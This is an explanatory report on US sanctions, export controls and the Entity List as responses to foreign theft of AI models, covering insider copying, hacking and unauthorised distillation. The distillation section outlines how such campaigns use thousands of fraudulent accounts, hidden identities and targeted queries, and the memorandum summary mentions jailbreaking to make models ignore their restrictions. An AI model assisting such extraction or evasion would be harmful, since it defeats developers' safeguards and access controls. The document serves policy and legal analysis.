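# Sanctions and export controls against foreign companies that steal AI models

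## How AI models are taken, and why governments turn to sanctions

Governments use sanctions and export controls to restrict dealings with particular foreign people and companies. The United States has long used both against weapons programmes, terrorist groups and hostile states. In October 2026 it sanctioned a Chinese start-up over artificial intelligence (AI) secrets taken from Google, and that year its officials also threatened similar penalties against Chinese companies that copy American AI models by sending them huge numbers of questions. Those threats raise problems of law and proof, because copying a model this way can look very much like ordinary use.

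### What there is to take

The behaviour of a large AI model, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, depends on its weights, a very long list of numbers set during training. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) distinguishes two broad stages of training. Pretraining builds a model's basic capabilities and takes a great deal of computing power, and post-training then refines how the model performs specific tasks. The finished weights contain the results of both stages, so anyone who has the file and enough suitable chips can run the model, with or without the developer's consent.

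For that reason, the leading US companies keep the weights of their best models on servers they control and sell access to the models instead. Customers type questions into a chat window or write programs that send questions through an application programming interface (API), which lets one piece of software send requests to another. Customers receive the model's answers but never see its weights.

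Other developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Several of the Chinese companies at the centre of the dispute do this, and Americans use their models. O'Brien (2026), in *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*, reported that Anysphere, the San Francisco maker of the coding tool Cursor, had acknowledged building its latest product on a model from Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer. Governments cannot recall the copies once the weights are published.

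### Three ways of taking a model

Insiders can copy files, and the best-documented AI case is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential material from Google's network to his personal cloud account, according to trial evidence in China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). While still at Google, he negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and founded another, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

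According to the US Department of Justice, the documents Ding took covered Google's custom AI chips, its network cards, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. They describe equipment for training models, not a model itself, so a rival who could rebuild it would still have to do the training. An employee with access to a model's weights could take them in much the same way, although the weights of a large model make a far bigger file than a few thousand pages and are harder to move unnoticed.

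A hacker who breaks into a developer's network and copies the weights gets more than Ding did, because the hacker has the whole model at full strength and doesn't need to train it. Government Executive (2026) reported that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 directed the defence secretary and the head of the National Security Agency to work with companies on security protocols against the theft, copying or compromise of advanced models. The hacking cases that have led to sanctions so far concern other matters, such as critical infrastructure and the trade in hacking tools, but they are precedents for using sanctions against hackers who steal models.

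A rival can also reproduce much of a model's ability without breaking in or stealing its weights, through distillation, which means training one AI model on the answers of another. The method is common and often lawful. A developer may, for example, use its own large model to teach a smaller and cheaper one. A rival that distils a model against its owner's wishes typically opens many accounts and hides its identity, since the owner would close them if it knew whose they were. It then sends questions chosen to draw out the abilities it wants, such as writing software or working through a problem in steps, and trains its own model on the stored questions and answers until that model gives similar answers. Each exchange may look like ordinary paid use, and whether the practice amounts to theft under US law is contested.

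In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of conducting 16 million exchanges with Claude through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Defense One's *China has 'deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns' to steal US AI models* (2026). OpenAI made a similar charge against DeepSeek in a letter to a House committee that month. In September Anthropic said it had disrupted further efforts by several developers, including Moonshot and another Chinese company, Zhipu.

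How much a distiller gains is less clear. White House officials, who have reason to stress the damage, concede that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original", though they can seem comparable on selected tests at a fraction of the cost. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told VOA that blocking distillation would hurt some Chinese laboratories soonest in post-training, the stage at which they prepare intermediate releases. Pretraining a new flagship model still takes large numbers of chips, even if the developer has collected another model's answers. Moonshot denies that the gains in its Kimi K3 model came from distillation and credits changes to the model's architecture. Even Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which argues for sanctions, concedes that the public record does not yet show how central distillation is to any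 particular laboratory's work.

### Why lawsuits and indictments seldom reach the company

The usual remedies for stolen secrets are a civil suit for damages and a criminal prosecution. US authorities were able to prosecute Ding because they caught him before he left the United States, according to FDD's *Justice Department Marks First Successful Prosecution of Chinese AI-Related Economic Espionage* (2026). A federal jury convicted him in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The judge later dismissed the espionage counts and sentenced him to 12 months in prison, and the Justice Department is appealing the dismissal, according to KSAT's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). But the verdict applied only to Ding, and his prison sentence took nothing from Zhisuan, the Shanghai company he founded, or from its backers.

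Now suppose that, unlike in Ding's case, the only defendant is a Chinese developer with no office, staff or bank account in the United States. The American company that sues it must first persuade a US court that the court has jurisdiction over the developer, and must have the legal papers delivered in China. If the developer doesn't appear, the court may enter a default judgment, but the company can collect only where the developer has property, and the courts there need not honour an American judgment. The company also loses discovery, the stage at which a US court orders each side to hand over documents. This is a serious loss in a distillation case, because the best evidence of what a model learned from is in its developer's own training records.

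US federal courts do not try defendants who have never appeared before them, and the United States has no extradition treaty with China. An indictment of someone who stays in China is therefore a public accusation that also puts the person at risk of arrest if they travel. Such indictments have some value, and the Justice Department still brings them, but they do very little harm to the accused person's employer.

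Sanctions and export controls avoid all this because US officials can order American banks, investors, suppliers and customers not to deal with the foreign company. Nobody has to bring that company before a judge first. A change of attitude in Washington has also played a part, according to *What Every Multinational Should Know About… The First Use of Economic Sanctions*, the law firm Foley & Lardner's guide to the first use of a 2023 statute on trade-secret theft. US authorities, the firm writes, increasingly regard the theft of strategically important intellectual property as a national security matter as well as a private commercial dispute.

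Sanctions and export controls hurt a company only to the extent that it wants something Americans can withhold, such as dollars, investment, chips or customers. A developer that sells and borrows at home and runs on Chinese chips has much less to lose than one that rents American hardware abroad.

### Who may be paid, and who may be supplied

Sanctions restrict money and business dealings. The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the Treasury Department, runs the financial side. Formally naming a target is called designation, and its most severe usual consequence is blocking. In a Russian hacking-tools case of February 2026, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, blocking froze all the designated parties' property within US jurisdiction and generally barred Americans from doing business with them, including paying them or accepting payment from them.

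The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls, which govern goods, software and technology. Its best-known instrument is the Entity List, which names foreign parties to whom nobody may supply US-controlled items without a BIS licence. According to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, BIS reviews applications under the most recent AI-related listings with a presumption of denial, so the requirement comes close to a ban. A listing does not freeze a company's assets, so the company may still hold dollars, and Americans may generally still buy from it.

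A Biden administration rule of January 2025 also required a licence to export the weights of certain advanced models, but the government never enforced it, and BIS formally removed it on November 19, 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Its removal makes little difference to theft, because the requirement restrained lawful owners who wanted to send weights abroad, and thieves would ignore it. Commerce can still restrict what a company may obtain after it has copied a model.

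Two more departments take part. The Justice Department, with the FBI, investigates and prosecutes. The State Department conducts diplomacy and chooses targets under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act (PAIPA), the 2023 statute that provides sanctions for significant theft of US trade secrets. Ding's case involved all four departments except Commerce. Justice and the FBI investigated him. On October 19, 2026, the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan under PAIPA, along with the Beijing start-up investor MiraclePlus and three entities connected with it, on the ground that MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money. MiraclePlus denies having invested, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. OFAC then put all five on a list for penalties short of full blocking. Americans may not invest in them or buy significant amounts of their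 shares or debt.

The departments can also act on the same day. In 2024, the US Treasury announced sanctions against hackers linked to China who had targeted critical infrastructure, the Justice Department unsealed indictments of seven people, and the State Department offered a reward for information, according to NE Herald's *US Treasury sanctions China-linked hackers for targeting American critical infrastructure*. Britain imposed matching sanctions. The sanctions took effect at once, although the indictments could not bring anyone in China to trial.

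### Threats and listings in 2026

The White House set out its position on distillation on April 23, 2026, in a memorandum known as NSTM-4. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, addressed it to the heads of executive departments and agencies. He wrote that the government had information showing "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distill U.S. frontier AI systems" by foreign entities based mainly in China. He said they used proxy accounts and jailbreaking, which means writing prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. He did not name any companies. Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* gives a neutral summary.

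The memorandum commits the government to three defensive steps: telling US companies what it learns about such campaigns, helping the companies coordinate with each other, and developing best practices for detection and defence. It also promises to "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable, which binds the government to very little. Some of this caution is probably because President Trump was due to meet China's leader, Xi Jinping, in Beijing three weeks later. Still, on April 24 the State Department reportedly instructed its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent a formal message to Beijing, according to Just Security. In the same week the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, that would set up a process for identifying and punishing those who copy American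 models.

*US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than a hundred other Chinese companies to the Entity List, but that the administration held off in June to avoid friction with Beijing. The case against DeepSeek was based on its alleged support for China's military and intelligence services, not on distillation, according to Collins (2026) in *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence*.

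Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the most direct threat on July 22. He wrote on X that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" when Chinese firms carry out covert, industrial-scale distillation attacks that "cross the line into IP theft" (Güldoğan, 2026). In the same post, he said the administration supports open-source AI. His wording allows for distillation that does not cross the line, but does not specify where the line is. The next day, Stan (2026) reported in *White House* that a White House official had accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by distilling US models and using banned Nvidia chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed.

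*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) confirmed in mid-October that the government had put no open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation, and by early December there was no sign of such a listing or of sanctions over distillation. BIS has, however, listed one accused company and a subsidiary of another for other reasons. It listed Zhipu in January 2025 on the ground that its research helped to modernise China's military. On November 23, 2026 it listed Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba, in a case about the diversion of AI chips, as CNA reported in *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal*. Alibaba calls the listing erroneous and says that Apex never diverted restricted chips. BIS cited a significant risk of diversion but no specific violation by Apex, according to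 *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary* in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

A chip rule currently puts the most pressure on the accused developers. Since November 19, BIS has required licences for advanced chips going to data centres anywhere in the world that provide large amounts of remote computing power to companies headquartered in China. Some operators that already provide such services have until February 17, 2027 to obtain permission to continue. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from about six months to a year or more if it loses overseas computing entirely, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The rule applies to Chinese companies in general, including those not accused of copying.

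## Freezing assets for trade-secret theft and hacking

Unlike the chip rule, which applies to a company because of where it has its headquarters, freezing a company's assets for taking American technology requires US officials to make a finding about what the company did. There are three main legal bases for such a freeze. PAIPA covers the theft of trade secrets by any method. Executive Order 13694, which President Obama signed in April 2015, covers hacking and the commercial use of what hackers steal. Section 1637 of the defence authorisation act for 2015 covers industrial espionage over computer networks. All three rely on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), the legal base of most US sanctions, for the power to freeze property.

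### What counts as an offence under PAIPA

Section 1709 of title 50 of the U.S. Code sets out the offence. The president must determine that a foreign person "has knowingly engaged in, or benefitted from, significant theft of trade secrets" belonging to US persons. Since July 2024 the secretary of state has made this determination on the president's behalf.

PAIPA's sanctions do not apply to US persons, which the Act defines to include citizens, permanent residents, companies formed under US law, and anyone in the United States, whatever their nationality. An engineer who copies files in a California office therefore can't be sanctioned under PAIPA while they remain in the country, and prosecutors have to deal with them. The Act is meant for people and companies abroad that receive the files.

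A foreign company need not have taken part in the theft; benefitting from it is enough. Officials also don't have to show that its managers actually knew, because Congress defined "knowingly" to include cases where a person "should have known". A start-up that hires a rival's engineer and then finds thousands of pages of the rival's internal designs on its own servers could hardly claim it had no reason to know. Foley & Lardner warns that a company can face the same risk through more ordinary dealings, such as when a joint-venture partner passes on protected information or a supplier uses it in production.

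Congress took the definition of a trade secret from the criminal law on economic espionage. Roughly, it means information that has value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The weights of a closed model fit this definition well, since the developer keeps them on its own servers and would lose much of its advantage if rivals had them. Lawyers disagree about whether a model's answers, which the developer sells to anyone with an account, can contain a trade secret. The Act does not cover patents, trademarks or copyrights, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis's *An Initial Look at PAIPA's Scope and Legal Risks* (2023).

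PAIPA does not define "significant" or "theft". The main civil statute on trade secrets uses the word "misappropriation" instead, and Mondaq's *Open Questions Add Uncertainty To Scope And Impact Of New Trade Secret* suggests that Congress may have chosen "theft" to import the criminal standard. If so, a company could lose a civil suit over a secret without having committed theft under PAIPA. The same article notes that the theft apparently need not happen in the United States, as long as the secret's owner is a US person.

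The theft must also have contributed materially to a significant threat to the country's national security, foreign policy, economic health or financial stability, or be reasonably likely to result in one. Because an economic threat is enough, officials do not have to show any military use. The law firm Steptoe expects the administration to read this requirement broadly enough to cover strategically important AI. The argument would be easy to make for the weights of a leading model, and harder for those of an older one that free open-weight models already match.

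Finally, the theft must have occurred on or after January 5, 2023, the day President Biden signed the Act. Linwei Ding began copying Google's documents in 2022, so the Act does not cover some of his uploads.

### From the report to the penalty

The penalties depend on a report to Congress. The first was due by July 4, 2023, 180 days after the Act was signed, and the president must submit at least one a year after that. Each report must name the foreign persons responsible, describe the nature, aim and outcome of each theft, and assess whether the chief executive or directors of a named company took part in the theft or benefitted from it. The report must be unclassified, although the president may put sensitive evidence in a classified annex.

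Once the latest report names a company, the president must impose at least five of twelve measures. The two most severe are blocking the company's property and adding it to the Entity List. According to Mondaq's *Potential Sanctions For Alleged Intellectual Property Theft On The Horizon?*, blocking would do the most damage to a company's operations in the United States, while being on the Entity List would hurt it elsewhere by cutting off its access to American goods and technology.

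Four more measures block US bank loans to the company above $10 million in a year, its foreign-exchange dealings, its bank transfers, and significant American investment in its shares or debt. The government can also refuse to buy from the company, deny it support from the Export-Import Bank, which finances US exports, and oppose loans to it at institutions such as the World Bank. The president can bar its officers and controlling shareholders from the country, or apply any of these measures to its chief executive. The twelfth measure applies only to financial institutions, which can lose the right to act as primary dealers in US government debt or to hold government funds.

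The Act sets how many measures the president must impose, but not how severe they must be. Five of the milder ones, such as the loss of Export-Import Bank backing, World Bank loans, federal contracts, large American loans and visas, would have little effect on a Shanghai start-up that sells only in China. The State Department has already used this discretion in the October 2026 case, when it did not impose full blocking on the five Chinese entities.

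The Act allows no such choice for individuals. The president must block the property of any foreign individual the report names, refuse them a visa and revoke any they already hold, so a founder can face harsher sanctions than the company.

PAIPA also covers anyone who supports a theft, companies that a thief owns or controls, and executives of designated companies. It does not allow sanctions on the import of goods, so an American company that wants to block imports made with its trade secrets has to go to the US International Trade Commission, whose investigations usually take 16 to 18 months, according to Foley & Lardner. The president may waive PAIPA sanctions in the national interest but must tell Congress why within 15 days. The Act expires on January 5, 2030, unless Congress extends it.

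### What blocking does to a company with little in America

Freezing assets has no effect on a company that has none under US jurisdiction, and a Chinese AI start-up may well have none. The ban on dealing with such a company still hurts it. The ban covers transactions by US persons and any transaction within or passing through the United States, according to the Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions China-based Hacker Involved in the Compromise of Sensitive U.S. Victim*.

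Dollar payments often pass through the United States even when neither party is American. Suppose a blocked company in Shanghai asks a bank in Singapore to pay a data centre in Malaysia in dollars. The banks at either end normally settle such a payment through their accounts at American banks. The American bank has to freeze the money and report it to OFAC. The Singapore bank also risks penalties under PAIPA, which apply to anyone who causes a violation. OFAC can impose civil fines on a strict liability basis, without having to show that the bank knew about the violation.

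Under the original Executive Order 13694, printed in the Federal Register (2015), OFAC may designate a bank or anyone else who provides significant help, including financial support or services, to a person blocked under the order. PAIPA's clause on supporters covers support for the theft but not later dealings with the thief. Blocking a company under both the cyber order and PAIPA therefore deters foreign banks from dealing with it more than blocking it under PAIPA alone.

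A large bank outside the United States earns little from one sanctioned start-up compared with the value of its access to dollars, so it will often close the account rather than examine each payment. Cloud operators and investors who depend on American customers or lenders have similar reasons for caution. The company can still pay its staff, sell at home and keep yuan accounts at Chinese banks that do no American business.

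### Three years without a case

PAIPA was first used more than three years after it was signed, even though Congress had made the sanctions mandatory. The first reporting deadline, in July 2023, passed without a report, and Biden had not yet given the job to any department. He did so in the White House's *Delegation of Functions and Authorities Under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act* (2024), issued on July 19, 2024, after the second deadline had also passed. Under the memorandum, as printed in the U.S. Code, the State Department identifies the offenders and chooses the measures, while the Treasury blocks the individuals. Intelligence, justice and commerce officials must supply their information at least 90 days before each report is due.

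Lawyers also saw problems in the Act itself. Morgan Lewis' *Are US Intellectual Property–Based Sanctions Imminent?* (October 2024) noted that the government had issued no regulations. Nobody had settled how much proof a determination needed, or whether a court first had to find that a theft had occurred. The firm was especially doubtful about timing. Each report after the first covers the year before it is due, and on the firm's reading the State Department could act only on thefts from that year, though companies often discover such thefts much later.

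The wording allows looser readings. The year may limit when the president makes the determination rather than when the thief acted, and a company may keep benefitting long after a theft. The State Department seems to have adopted one of these readings, because it sanctioned Ding's start-up in October 2026 although he downloaded Google's files in December 2023.

The legal gaps explain only part of the delay. The State Department had the job for 19 months before it named anyone. OFAC had been able to sanction the theft of trade secrets by computer since 2015, but Steptoe notes that earlier administrations rarely did. They seem to have lacked the will more than the power. PAIPA could not fix this, because its mandatory sanctions apply only to those the president has chosen to name. Steptoe expects the annual report to Congress to push the government to use the Act at least once a year, but two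 presidential deadlines had already passed without consequence.

### Stolen exploits and a Russian broker

The first case came on February 24, 2026, and stemmed from thefts at Trenchant, a unit of the American defence contractor L3Harris. Between 2022 and 2025, Peter Williams, an Australian general manager there, stole eight zero-day exploits, which are techniques for attacking software through unpatched flaws. His employer sold such tools only to the US government and selected allies.

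Williams sold the stolen tools for $1.3 million in cryptocurrency to Operation Zero, a Russian broker formally named Matrix LLC, according to the State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates For Theft* (2026). The broker advertises openly and sells to the Russian government, among others. The Dallas Express reported that it had offered rewards for exploits against American software. It resold the stolen tools to at least one unauthorised user, according to Nextgov's *Treasury sanctions Russian firm said to have stolen and sold US cyber* (2026).

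The State Department designated Operation Zero and its director and sole owner, Sergey Zelenyuk, for the theft itself. It also designated Special Technology Services, a company Zelenyuk had set up in the United Arab Emirates to do business in Asia and the Middle East. It designated that company because he owned or controlled it, so it did not have to show that the company had ever handled an exploit. The department believed Zelenyuk had created the company partly to get around US sanctions on Russian bank accounts. If so, losing access to foreign banking mattered enough to him that he went to some trouble to restore it.

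The State Department imposed five measures on each of the two companies: blocking, the limit on US bank loans, and the bans on foreign exchange, bank transfers and American investment. It did not use the Entity List. The last four measures added almost nothing, because Americans may not lend to, invest in or move money for a company that OFAC has blocked.

On the same day, the Treasury blocked Zelenyuk, both companies, and four associates under Executive Order 13694. The associates included Zelenyuk's assistant, a suspected member of the Trickbot cybercrime gang, and another exploit brokerage. Since the cyber order was enough to freeze everyone's assets, using PAIPA mainly showed that the government was now willing to do so.

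The evidence was unusually good because Williams had pleaded guilty in October 2025. A judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison on the day of the sanctions. PAIPA does not require a conviction, but in Ding's case too, a jury had convicted the insider before the State Department sanctioned the companies. If a hacker in China copied a model's weights, officials would probably have to act without a conviction.

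The Operation Zero case is the closest precedent for the sale of stolen weights. An exploit, like a file of weights, works for anyone who has a copy, and its owner depends on keeping it secret. The law firm King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets Stolen* (2026) concludes from the case that the government will sanction brokers who buy and resell stolen technology as well as the thieves. A foreign AI company that paid an insider for a model's weights would be in much the same position as Operation Zero.

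### The cyber sanctions order

OFAC can use Executive Order 13694 more quickly than PAIPA because it does not have to wait for a report to Congress. It can also use the order against thefts that took place before 2023. But the order's only penalty is blocking, so officials cannot use it to impose something milder.

One clause of the original order covered anyone who received or used stolen trade secrets outside the United States, either as a commercial entity or for private gain. The secrets had to have been misappropriated "through cyber-enabled means", and the user had to know that they were misappropriated. The misappropriation also had to pose a significant threat, a test that PAIPA repeats almost word for word.

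Biden widened this clause in his last week in office, through the White House's *Executive Order on Strengthening and Promoting Innovation in the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025). The clause now covers intellectual property and confidential business information, so officials no longer have to prove that what the company used was a trade secret. It also requires only a "threat", where the 2015 text required a significant one. The amended order still requires a significant threat under its ground for breaking into computers, which the Treasury cited when it designated hackers in the following weeks. The Congressional Research Service's *Changes to National Cyber Policy in the Trump Administration* therefore overstates the change when it describes the order's "significant" threshold as removed altogether.

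In June 2025, President Trump limited the order to foreign persons. The stated aim was to prevent its misuse against domestic political opponents (Jackson, 2025, *Trump Guts Biden-Era Cyber Order, Ends Sanctions for Domestic Hackers*). The order can still be used against foreign AI companies.

For a company that uses stolen material, the cyber order's requirements are now looser than PAIPA's on what the material was and how great a threat the theft posed. Its knowledge requirement is stricter because, as worded, the company must know that the material was misappropriated, not merely be in a position where it should have known. The order also requires that someone took the material by computer, whereas PAIPA applies to theft by any means.

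Congress added a similar power, section 1710 of title 50, in April 2024. Its main clause covers hacking and has no separate provision for those who use stolen secrets. Unusually, the chair and the senior minority-party member of certain committees can jointly ask whether a particular foreign person has carried out such an attack. The Treasury then has 120 days to decide, and must report whether the government intends to impose sanctions. If hackers stole a model's weights, these committee leaders could use this procedure to make the Treasury take a position on a suspect.

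### Hacking contractors in China

The Treasury has often used the cyber order against private Chinese companies that hack for the state or employ people who do, designating at least five between March 2024 and March 2025. They include Wuhan Xiaoruizhi, the target of the joint action with Britain in 2024, and Sichuan Juxinhe, a cybersecurity company. Sichuan Juxinhe took direct part in the Salt Typhoon intrusions into several major American telephone and internet companies, according to the department's *Treasury Sanctions Company Associated with Salt Typhoon and Hacker Associated with Treasury* (2025).

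The March 2025 case against Shanghai Heiying comes closest to the theft of commercial technology. Zhou Shuai founded the company in 2010 and still owns most of it. Since at least 2018 he has sold stolen data and access to hacked computer networks. Some of the data came from Yin Kecheng, a former Heiying employee whom OFAC had already sanctioned over a breach of the Treasury's network. Zhou and Yin's victims included technology companies, and in early 2021 Zhou brokered the sale of documents stolen from an American defence contractor. The Treasury believes that Chinese intelligence almost certainly supplied the list of targets he was using in 2020.

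The Treasury designated Zhou for his part in unauthorised access to computers, and Heiying because he owned or controlled it or it had acted for him. It did not cite the clause on using stolen information for gain, although Zhou had plainly made money from stolen documents. Unauthorised access was probably easier to prove, because officials have to establish who took part in the intrusion. To prove the use of stolen information, they also have to establish what the information was, who received it and whether the recipient knew where it came from.

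These designations seem unlikely to have stopped the hacking, since a contractor paid by Chinese intelligence has little need for dollars. In *The US Playbook for Digital Warfare*, Friedman (2026) concedes that sanctions and prosecutions do not necessarily stop an adversary's operations, but defends them, arguing that they raise costs, expose the people involved and constrain their networks. Sanctions would hurt an AI developer with business abroad more than they hurt a hacking contractor.

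### The unused power of 2014

Congress had created a separate sanctions power in December 2014, four months before Obama signed the cyber order. Section 1637, now section 1708 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, lets the president freeze the assets of any foreign person who knowingly takes part in or benefits from the significant appropriation of American technology or proprietary information through cyber espionage. "Proprietary information" includes source code, technical designs, and research and development data, if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep them confidential.

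Section 1637 is in some ways the broadest of the three laws. Officials need not show a threat to the country, and a company is liable if it should have known of the espionage. However, blocking is optional, and the annual reports that Congress required ended with 2020. OFAC's page on the cyber programme, *Sanctions Related to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, lists PAIPA and IEEPA among the programme's legal bases but not section 1637. The Treasury's announcements about Chinese contractors cite the executive order instead.

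### Insiders, hackers and distillers

When an insider copies a model's weights for a foreign company, PAIPA is the obvious law to use, because officials do not have to show that the theft was a computer crime. It is less clear whether the other two laws apply. The Treasury did use the cyber order against Operation Zero, whose supplier was an insider, but the stolen goods were hacking tools, which fit a cyber order more naturally than a file of weights would. Section 1637 requires espionage "in cyberspace", which Congress defined to include computer systems, so it may well cover an employee who copies files from the company's network.

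All three laws apply to a hacker who breaks in and copies the weights. OFAC would probably block the hacker for the intrusion, as it did Zhou. If the developer that runs the model had nothing to do with the break-in, officials would have to sanction it under PAIPA or the cyber order's clause on using stolen trade secrets. PAIPA would be easier to use if the developer bought the weights without asking where they came from, since officials could argue that nobody legitimately sells the weights of a closed model.

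Unauthorised distillation fits these sanctions least well, because the distiller receives only answers that the model's owner chose to sell. PAIPA applies only if those answers, taken in bulk, amount to a trade secret. The cyber order no longer requires a trade secret, but officials would still have to treat the answers as intellectual property or confidential information, and collecting them as misappropriation. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* concludes only that the order "might reach this conduct", and considers the legal basis for using PAIPA less settled. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the think tank IAPS, is more favourable to using PAIPA and repeats IAPS's earlier recommendation that the government consider designating distillers under it.

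Just Security favors a new executive order under IEEPA, written specifically for the misappropriation of American AI. The order could include penalties milder than blocking, such as barring American cloud companies from renting computing power for training to the developers concerned. The proposal would start by adding DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to the Entity List, for which officials need only reasonable cause to believe that a company threatens US security or foreign policy interests. It would leave blocking the developers themselves until last.

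## The Entity List: cutting a company off from US technology

Just Security proposes putting companies that copy models on the Entity List. Officials could do this without deciding whether copying is theft. BIS's *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities*, part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), requires "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that a foreign company has been involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests, or that there is a significant risk it will be.

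The regulation gives five examples of such activities: supporting terrorism, strengthening the military of a government that sponsors terrorism, certain dealings in conventional weapons, obstructing US checks on where exported goods went, and conduct that risks breaking the export rules. Technology theft is not among them, but the examples are not exhaustive. In 2018 Commerce added Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese chipmaker accused of profiting from stolen trade secrets, to the Entity List.

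### From proposal to publication

The End-User Review Committee decides who goes on the list. The Commerce Department chairs it, the State, Defense and Energy departments are members, and the Treasury joins where appropriate. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, any member can propose a name, and the committee must vote within 30 days after the chair circulates the proposal, unless all the members agree to wait. A majority is enough to add a company. An outvoted department can appeal to two higher interagency bodies and then to the president. BIS drafts the entry and publishes it in the Federal Register, and suppliers have no duty to act on the listing until then.

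The rules set a deadline for the committee's vote but none for publishing a listing, so BIS could hold back DeepSeek's listing after the committee had approved it. The 2025 approvals also covered ChangXin Memory Technologies, China's top maker of memory chips, according to The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China’s DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (2026). As of June 2026, BIS had published no additions to the list since October 2025. Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said this was the longest gap in more than a decade.

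Getting off the list is harder than getting on because removal requires a unanimous vote, so any one department can block it. A company can ask the committee in writing to remove it, a right that BIS (2008) set out in the same rule that widened the grounds for listing. The committee's answer is the government's final decision on the request, unless it is challenged in court.

BIS can also write privately to a particular supplier to say that shipments to a certain party need a licence, which lawyers call an "is informed" letter. It can do this on the same standard of reasonable cause, or because it thinks the party is a front for a listed company. The letter binds only the supplier that receives it, so other suppliers may keep shipping. But it lets officials stop a sale without publicly accusing a Chinese company, which an administration worried about Beijing's reaction might well prefer.

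### Which goods need a licence

Each entry on the list states which items need a licence and how officials will judge applications, as BIS explains. Entries often cover everything subject to the EAR, which includes American-made goods wherever they are, American software and technology, and foreign goods that contain more than a set share of controlled American parts. The exceptions that let exporters ship some goods without applying are almost never available. The licence requirement applies whether the listed company is the buyer, the end user or only a middleman. It also applies to foreign sellers, so a dealer in Singapore needs a US licence to resell American servers to a listed company in Beijing.

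The foreign direct product rule extends this to many goods with no American parts. Suppose a factory in Taiwan makes a processor designed in China. The processor never passes through the United States, but the factory almost certainly uses American machines, and the designers probably used American software. Under BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, a foreign-made item can come under US export control if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant where an essential piece of equipment is the direct product of such technology.

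BIS applies this rule to a company on the Entity List only if it adds a footnote to the company's entry. Footnote 1 dates from an August 2020 rule, according to BIS's *Foreign Direct Product Rules*, and BIS wrote it with the Chinese telecoms company Huawei in mind. Footnote 4 covers a slightly longer list of American technologies than footnote 1. Under either footnote, a foreign supplier needs a licence if it knows that the listed company is a party to the sale, or that the item will go into equipment the company makes, buys or orders.

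When BIS listed Megaspeed, the Singapore-based company in the chip-diversion case, in November 2026, it gave neither the company nor its six listed affiliates footnote 4. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told Tom's Hardware that the listing would therefore have essentially no effect on Megaspeed's purchases of Nvidia processors, because most of them come from factories in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware disagreed. A separate foreign direct product rule for advanced computing already puts those processors under US control worldwide, so the listing's presumption of denial should apply to them. On this view, the missing footnote leaves a gap only for less powerful foreign-made processors, networking chips and other data-centre hardware. That gap is still useful to an AI developer, since training a large model means connecting thousands of processors.

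### What an AI developer would lose

A listing would have a limited effect on access to the most powerful chips, because Chinese developers already need a licence to get them. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that since November 2023 this requirement has covered any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the office that receives the chips is in another country. A listing would mainly reduce a developer's chances of getting a licence. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* moved sales to China of the Nvidia H200, an older but still powerful AI chip, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. A listed developer would generally face a presumption of denial again.

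The bigger change would be in ordinary goods. An unlisted Chinese company can buy most office computers, storage systems, network switches, spare parts and commercial software without a licence. If the company were listed for everything subject to the EAR, all of these would need a licence, including software updates. The free programming tools that most AI researchers use would stay available, since the EAR does not cover openly published software.

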